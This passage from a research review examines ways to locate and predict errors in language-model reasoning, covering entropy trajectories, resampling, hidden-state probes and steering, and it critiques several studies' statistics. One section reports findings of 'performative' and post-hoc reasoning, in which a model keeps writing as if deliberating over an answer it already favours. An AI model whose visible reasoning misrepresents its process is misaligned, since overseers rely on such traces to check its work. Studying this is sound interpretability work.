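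One pair of responses from Qwen-3 shows how hard it is to interpret individual peaks. The question was how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. The model considered both the difference, 25 percentage points, and the ratio, 200%, and wrongly chose the ratio near token 500. Uncertainty there was about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks were at the opening of the trace and at the heading "Final Answer", so someone who looked only for the highest peak would have missed the mistake.

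### Repairing a response near an entropy peak

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) used entropy to choose where a model should rewrite its answer. They first sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 questions in MATH500. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 questions. Average entropy was higher in the wrong responses on 88% of these questions, with a median increase of 84%. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this result because the comparison is between responses to the same question.

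They then pooled the responses from all questions and tested how well three summaries predicted a wrong answer.

| Summary of entropy | Average in right responses | Average in wrong responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |
| Largest jump between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Average over the response | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |

The average predicted errors best and the peak worst. This weakens the case for a method that starts from the peak, though predicting whether a response is wrong is a different task from choosing where to rewrite it. An average can't show where to rewrite. Still, if mistakes usually caused one spike that stood out, the peak should have separated right from wrong responses better than it did.

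A mistake may also cause high entropy. The responses were sampled at temperature 1, where the model answered 48% of MATH500 correctly, compared with 67% at temperature 0.25. Some of the errors therefore probably began with an unlucky token, and the model may have been uncertain afterwards because it was continuing unusual text.

REWIND repairs a response in four steps:

1. It finds the token with the highest entropy.
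2. It looks at that token and the five before it, and picks the one where entropy rose most from the previous token.
3. It moves back to just after the nearest punctuation mark or line break within ten tokens, if there is one.
4. The model rewrites everything from there, and a score based on the two texts' probabilities determines whether to keep the new version.

Ding and colleagues added this to Power Sampling, a method that repeatedly rewrites a response from random points and favours more probable text. They ran ten random rewrites and one REWIND rewrite for each of 16 blocks of text, which generated about nine times as many tokens as writing one response. They also started the extra rewrite in other places to test whether the location mattered.

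| Where the extra rewrite started | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No extra rewrite | 72.6% |
| At a random punctuation mark or line break | 73.2% |
| Near the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| Near a random token in the short window before the peak | 75.2% |
| Near the largest rise in that window | 77.6% |

Starting near the peak helped more than starting at a random point. Starting at the peak itself worked slightly worse than starting at a random token just before it, which fits the idea that uncertainty often peaks after the text has gone wrong. But the ranking of the variants with the closest scores is doubtful, because results for the main methods had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.0 points across runs.

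The result also depends on details of the method. When Ding and colleagues replaced entropy with one minus the probability of the top token, a closely related measure, accuracy fell to 70.6%. Adding more punctuation marks to the list of places to restart gave 74.0%. The chosen settings may therefore have done well partly because they were the best of several on this benchmark. However, REWIND did better than Power Sampling in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.5 and 10 points. The 10-point gain was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to three problems.

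Compared with Power Sampling, REWIND corrected an average of 46 wrong answers per run on MATH500 and made 21 correct ones wrong. On 7.6% of all problems, the model was wrong without any noticeable spike in entropy. On another 14.8%, entropy spiked, but rewriting didn't produce a correct answer. Wrong responses also had lower entropy on questions the model seldom solved, so entropy was least useful on those questions.

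DeepConf (Ding et al., 2025) uses confidence to discard responses instead of repairing them. It combines the confidence of individual tokens, then filters out low-confidence responses or stops generating them. Because it only has to judge a response or a stretch of it, it doesn't need to find the token that caused the error.

### Rewarding a fall in entropy

Entropy can also serve as a training target. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, found that reasoning traces tended to be shorter when their entropy fell steadily, and designed a reward to encourage this. If H_t is the entropy at reasoning step t, the reward is

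S_t = γ · S_t−1 + (H_t−1 − H_t), with S_1 = 0 and γ = 0.9

R = S_2 + S_3 + … + S_T

Only correct responses receive this reward. Adding up the falls in entropy would give H_1 − H_T, which depends only on the first and last steps. Xiong and colleagues introduced the running total S_t so that the steps in between would count too.

It matters less than the formula suggests. Collecting the terms for each step gives

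R = [(1 − γ^(T−1)) / (1 − γ)] · H_1 − Σ_(t=2 to T) γ^(T−t) · H_t

In a trace of 100 steps, the first step's entropy has a weight of about 10. The last step has a weight of −1, the step ten before it −0.35, and step 50 only −0.005. The reward is therefore close to ten times the first step's entropy minus a weighted average over roughly the last ten steps, with the factor of ten applied to the whole difference. If two long traces start and end with similar entropy, they receive almost the same reward, even if one declines smoothly and the other swings widely in the middle.

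The training nonetheless raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.1% to 68.0% and cut its average response from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800. Rewarding low average entropy also shortened responses, but left accuracy on AMC23 and AIME 2024 unchanged. Rewarding only H_1 − H_T barely shortened responses on some benchmarks. Averaging over the last several steps may simply give a steadier signal than relying on one.

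These results show that falling entropy can be a useful training target, but they do not show that it identifies correct reasoning in a model that was not trained this way. A model trained on this target may also learn to write with falling entropy whether or not its reasoning is sound, which would make the entropy slope less useful for detecting errors.

### Whether the shape adds anything to the average

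The evidence so far supports using average entropy to predict errors, but not the shape of the series. Ding and colleagues found that the average predicted errors better than either the peak or the largest jump, but did not test whether combining the three would improve on the average alone. Grünefeld and colleagues always included averages along with the slope and r². The weights on slope and r² in their regressions grew as more of the trace became available, but these weights are hard to interpret because the averages over the beginning and end of a trace already contain most of the information in its slope.

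Wei and colleagues found clearer differences in shape when they averaged entropy over many traces. Correct traces usually fell to a lower level than incorrect ones. But individual traces can overlap heavily even when the averages differ, as their near-chance results for single steps show. The lower final level can also be measured by averaging entropy over the end of each trace, without describing the shape in more detail.

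A direct test would be to train one classifier on average entropy and another on the average plus the slope, peak and largest jump, then compare them on new questions. The comparison would also need to control for response length, question difficulty and the model.

Longer responses tend to have higher peaks even when nothing else changes. If each token has a 1% chance of exceeding 3 nats, a response of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing such a peak, and one of 300 tokens has a 95% chance. If wrong responses are also longer, the peak will seem to predict errors partly because of length. The classifier that uses only average entropy should therefore also include the number of tokens.

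Difficult questions can raise both entropy and the error rate, so a classifier may learn to detect hard questions instead of wrong responses. *REWIND* avoids this problem for average entropy by comparing right and wrong responses to the same question, but its AUROC figures pool all the questions. Grünefeld and colleagues generated one greedy response per question, so their data can't separate the two explanations. Sampling several responses to each question and ranking them only against one another would separate them.

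The same entropy value can also mean different things in different models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, and Wei and colleagues found that the entropy of wrong traces generally fell in three models but stayed flat or rose on harder problems in two Qwen3 models. A pattern found in one model therefore needs testing on another before it is used there, ideally with the same questions, temperature and length limit.

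## Following the answer with few samples or from hidden states

Full resampling takes a lot of compute, while next-token entropy takes little but often reflects only a choice of wording. As intermediate options, researchers have tried sampling a handful of answers after each reasoning step and predicting the answer from the hidden states that the model computes anyway.

### Five answers after each step

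Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step of a solution, Zhao sampled five continuations from the model at temperature 0.7 and computed the entropy of the distribution of their answers. Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. For example, a solution with entropies of 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 and 0 is monotone, but one with 0.50, 0.67 and 0 is not.

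Monotone traces were right more often in every test.

| Model and problems | Share of traces that were monotone | Accuracy of monotone traces | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 in GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

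Accuracy also fell with each additional rise. On MATH-500, traces with one rise were right 43.4% of the time, those with two 24.2%, and those with three or more 9.7%.

The total fall in entropy between the first and last steps barely predicted whether the answer was right, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Zhao concludes that the shape of the series matters, rather than the size of the fall. A simpler explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. On an easy question, the model may be certain after the first step, so entropy can fall only a little, and the answer is usually right. On a hard question, entropy can start high and fall a lot even when the final answer is wrong.

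Zhao's text also misstates how many of the 79 non-monotone traces were correct. The number is 37, which matches the accuracy of 46.8%, but the text gives 42, the number that were wrong.

### What sampling noise does to the result

Five answers can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the measured entropy must be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61 nats. The smallest possible rise is just over 0.10, so when all five continuations give an answer, no tolerance from 0 to 0.10 can change the result. Zhao found exactly the same results with every tolerance tried in that range and nevertheless treats this as a sign of robustness.

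If the true chances stay at 90% for one answer and 10% for another throughout a trace, five samples taken at a step will all agree 59% of the time and split four to one 33% of the time. The measured entropy will rise between two neighbouring steps 27% of the time, even though the true chances haven't changed. Longer traces have more steps where a false rise can occur.

| Steps measured | Chance of at least one false rise |
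|---|---|
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 8 | 96% |

Zhao's traces averaged 4.9 steps. Consistent with this calculation, 81.2% of traces with three steps or fewer were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. Monotonicity was still weakly associated with accuracy after Zhao adjusted for length, so length does not fully explain the association.

If a model gives the same answer every time, its entropy never rises. The monotone label may therefore mostly identify traces in which the model was nearly certain throughout, and those would probably be more accurate anyway. Zhao compared the label with the entropy at the last step and with the total fall in entropy, but not with the average entropy over the trace. Without that comparison, the results can't show that the shape adds anything.

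Taking a few more samples doesn't solve the problem. The share of monotone traces was 84.3% with three samples per step, 73.7% with five and 69.8% with ten. Zhao attributes this decline to more samples detecting more rises, but noise alone would produce the same trend. If two answers had constant probabilities of 90% and 10%, a false rise would occur at 20% of steps with three samples, 27% with five and 34% with ten, because more samples allow smaller differences and the rule counts nearly all of them. Making chance rises above 0.01 nats rare would take more than 20,000 samples per step. A better rule would use a tolerance that depends on the number of samples.

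Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most common. If all five continuations give A after one step and all five give B after the next, the entropy stays at zero and the trace counts as monotone. But if a trace corrects a confident mistake gradually, its entropy must rise for a time.

The length limit may have affected the early steps too. Zhao stopped each continuation at 150 tokens, but the original solutions averaged 235 tokens, so a typical solution had about 190 left after the first of five steps. The software took a number from the end of each continuation, and if the continuation was unfinished, that number could be an intermediate result. This would raise the entropy at early steps and lower it later, as more continuations finished within the limit.

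### Repeated runs and a comparison with voting

The first result, a gap of 21.9 percentage points, is probably too large. The model's accuracy in that run was 63%, but it scored 89.5% on the full GSM8K test, from which Zhao had drawn the 300 problems at random. Chance can't explain such a difference, so something in the set-up must have changed. Three more runs of 300 problems, with different random seeds, gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, an average of 9.1. Together with the gap of 11.5 points on the full test, these results suggest a gap of roughly 10 points on GSM8K.

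Difficulty may explain part of what remains. In the first run, monotone traces still had 2.37 times the odds of being correct after Zhao adjusted for question length, trace length, and agreement among three complete solutions. But that agreement is a rough measure of difficulty, since an answer the model gives 70% of the time will appear in all three solutions about a third of the time.

Simple voting did at least as well with less computation. Zhao ranked the 300 problems by each method and kept the top 221 from each ranking.

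| Method | Accuracy on the 221 problems kept | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone traces | 68.8% | About 1,500 (estimate) |
| Agreement among three solutions | 70.6% | 831 |
| Agreement among five solutions | 69.7% | 1,386 |

The accuracies differ by four problems or fewer, which is too few to mean much, but sampling three complete solutions takes little more than half as much computation as sampling after each step. Sampling after each step is therefore hard to justify if the only aim is to decide which answers to trust. It can, however, show roughly where an answer changed, if more samples confirm the change.

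### Why the calibration error rose

Zhao also measured how well token probabilities at each step predicted the final result. Each step's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, plus 1.5, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The score's expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, and Zhao concludes that token confidence becomes less reliable as reasoning proceeds.

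The numbers don't support that conclusion. The average log-probability was so close to zero that every trace scored between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step, and Zhao notes that the average score hardly changed later. When every trace has nearly the same score, the calibration error is the gap between that score and the accuracy. At the first step, this is about 0.816 − 0.630 = 0.186. Only 42 traces had an eighth step (25 according to another of Zhao's tables), and the error of 0.312 at that step implies that about half of them were right. The error rose because long traces were wrong more often, which could happen without any change in confidence within a trace.

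### Predicting the outcome distribution with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state h_t by a table of learned weights W, adds constants b, and converts the resulting scores into a probability for each answer:

q_t = softmax(W h_t + b)

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether such a probe could replace resampling. They first used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the outcome distribution at each token of Llama-3.2 3B's responses to ten AQuA questions. They then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token. Their measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

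KL = Σ_a o_t(a) ln [o_t(a) / q_t(a)]

A probe on the model's eighth layer had an average error of 0.11, which is the error of predicting 58% and 42% when the true chances are 80% and 20%. Always predicting equal chances gave an error of 1.53, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85.

The main weakness is that Zur and colleagues held out token positions rather than questions, so the probes had trained on other tokens from the same responses. Neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution and related hidden states. A probe could therefore score well by identifying which response a token came from and roughly where it was. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by testing each probe only on questions absent from its training data, because states from one reasoning chain are strongly correlated.

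### What a second model's hidden states can show

The text might reveal where a response is heading. To check, Zur and colleagues gave Llama's responses to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Llama's outcome distribution. The error was 0.19, the same as predicting 50/50 when the true chances are 80% and 20%. This is worse than the 0.11 from Llama's own hidden states but far better than either simple baseline, so another model can extract much of the information by reading the text.

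Zur and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference comes from information in Llama's states that isn't in the text. Strictly speaking, there can be no such information, because the preceding text, including the prompt, determines both Llama's hidden states and its outcome distribution, up to rounding. The comparison can instead test how easily a linear probe extracts the answer from each model's states.

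Llama's states may make this easier because the same network will write the continuations. But Llama is also the larger model, and its hidden states have 3,072 numbers per token, compared with Gemma's 2,304, which gives the probe more to fit. With ten questions and no held-out responses, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that Llama uses the information a probe finds.

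A stronger control is to train a second model to make the prediction from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) uses this control on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The task was to predict whether the model would solve a logic question, using only the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. On held-out questions, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But a language model fine-tuned on the same text did about as well as the probe.

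Difficulty mattered here too, since token confidence and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did on a second set of 1,164 questions. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something about the particular response, at least on this task. A similar test on GSM8K was inconclusive because the model got 95% of the questions right.

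### Answers that probes can read before the text reveals them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on new questions and on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The probes used only part of a model's reasoning trace to predict which option, A to D, it would eventually choose.

A linear probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. It predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice on held-out MMLU questions with 32% accuracy, where chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their hidden states, was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. The linear probe probably did worse because many tokens, such as punctuation marks, carry little information about the answer. The poor result for linear probes on new questions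 is also a reason not to generalise from the low error on Llama's ten responses.

Without further training, the attention probe scored 68% for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The corresponding probe for GPT-OSS scored 51%. (As a control, the researchers also trained a probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. This says little about whether the real probe was reading an answer or working one out, because no probe can predict random labels for new questions.)

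Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the trace short and read the model's probabilities for the four letters. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the unfinished trace and name the answer the model seemed to be heading toward.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while Gemini often couldn't identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easier questions "performative", meaning the model keeps writing as if still working out an answer it already favours.

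Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the researchers told Gemini not to solve the question and to give no answer unless the trace contained clear evidence. On an easy question, anyone who knows the subject can guess the model's final choice without reading the trace. The early probe results therefore show that the answer was predictable, as full resampling would have, but not that the trace hid anything.

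The traces did reflect some real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the others. But individual instances did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so a word like "wait" does not reliably show when the answer changed.

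Probes might also save computation by stopping a model once its answer is clear. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps for different thresholds.

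### Finding the moment when the answer settles

Finding the exact point where an answer settles is harder than predicting the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* trained attention probes to find the sentence that most increased a model's confidence when forced to answer. It trained them on MATH-500 traces from three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters, then tested them on three unseen benchmarks covering harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science.

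Depending on the model and benchmark, the probes detected the change in 69–99% of traces and signalled too early in up to 21%. But they identified the exact sentence where it occurred in at most 25%, and the median delay ranged from 3% to 47% of the trace. On the logic puzzles, stopping one model at the probe's signal lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

These traces were also more likely than most to contain a clear change, because the study excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and traces in which confidence rose by less than 0.5. The labels also came from forced answers, so the probes learned to predict the results of forced answering rather than the outcome distribution.

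A change in the format of the prompt can be enough to make a probe fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoided sampling altogether on yes-or-no questions by computing

δ_t = ln P("yes" next) − ln P("no" next)

where each probability covers a complete way of stating the answer at that point. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B's preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the text gave the answer, depending on the version of the task. A linear readout of the hidden states had a correlation of about 0.95 with δ when the format was familiar. When the prompt used different wording and line labels, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. So the information was still present in a new format, but the readout no longer fitted it.

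### Steering before and after the answer settles

Probes show what researchers can read from hidden states, while steering tests whether changing those states changes the answer. Zur and colleagues collected 500 Llama responses that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended in other answers. They averaged the hidden states of each group and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. They added this vector at every token from a given token of the base path onward and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that gave the chosen answer, minus that answer's original probability in the outcome distribution.

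One question said that selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and asked for the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114, Llama wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted sharply to a 3% loss. Steering toward the correct answer had worked fairly well before that token, but then its success rate fell almost to zero.

Across the tokens of this response, the correlation between steering success and the original probability of the correct answer was 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average was 0.64 over four questions, which Zur and colleagues chose because Llama was uncertain about them. With ten continuations per token, each measurement has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

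They conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. This could be true even if the hidden states respond to steering in the same way throughout. Suppose the vector always multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by four. It would raise a probability of 40% to 73%, but a probability of 1% only to about 4%, so steering would seem to stop working once the answer had become unlikely. A better test would compare how much steering changes the odds before and after the fork, and include a random vector of the same size.

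*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) included such a control. It tested probes on five ordinary instruction-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters, using 500 new questions for each of four yes-or-no tasks. Linear probes could usually predict the final answer just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. Answers were hardest to predict on logical deduction, where the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88 and reasoning tended to improve accuracy most.

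Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering in unrelated directions did. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. Early hidden states therefore contain a direction that influences the answer. But Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token of the response, so it could have acted during the reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that the state before the first word had fixed the answer. In a reasoning model, neither kind of steering changed many answers.

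### How the methods compare

The right method depends on whether someone needs to find a fork, predict the answer early or only judge the finished response.

| Method | Extra cost for one response | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resampling | About 500,000 tokens for a 150-token response | Continuation from any prefix, and token probabilities | Small shifts, and forks at very unlikely tokens |
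| A few samples per step | About 1,500 tokens for a 235-token response | Continuation from any prefix | Moderate shifts, the exact token, and changes of answer if the analyst tracks only entropy |
| Forced answers | A few tokens at each position | Ability to cut the reasoning short | Answers that the model would reach only by reasoning further |
| Probes | Almost nothing after training | Hidden states, and responses to train on | Changes in unfamiliar questions or formats, and the exact moment of a change |
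| Next-token series | Almost nothing | Token probabilities | Confident mistakes, and whether a choice affects the answer |

Full resampling is the only one of these methods that directly estimates the outcome distribution at every token, so it is the standard for checking the others. Fewer samples can sometimes be enough. For one multiple-choice question, Bigelow and colleagues drew 20 continuations at every second token and smoothed the results. The curve closely matched one from 1,000 continuations at every token and took 1% of the compute.

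Forced answers take much less compute, but they can differ from the answers a model reaches by reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared answers forced before any reasoning with the answers a forecasting model gave most often when it reasoned freely. Forcing took 50 to 70 times less compute, but the two answers matched on only 67% of test questions.

Training a probe doesn't necessarily require resampling, because the final answer of an ordinary sampled response is one random draw from the outcome distribution at each earlier point. A probe trained on final answers from thousands of different questions can therefore learn to estimate outcome probabilities. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes this way. The probabilities were well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, but overconfident when the GPT-OSS probe was transferred from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond. A probe needs checking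 against real continuations whenever the model or the type of question changes.

Hidden states may still help judge a finished answer when only one response is available. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues report that their hidden-state method separated right answers from wrong ones better than existing methods on several question-answering datasets. But when Kirin already had several complete responses to each question, combining the early probe with the agreement among those responses gave no measurable improvement over agreement alone.

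To find a fork in a long trace, an analyst can use a probe or forced answers to choose where to resample. Drawing 200 continuations at each of ten suspicious positions takes 2,000 continuations, while drawing 30 at every token of a 4,000-token trace takes at least 120,000. Probes often respond late, so the search should begin well before the prediction changes. It will still miss any fork that does not change the probe's prediction or the forced answers.
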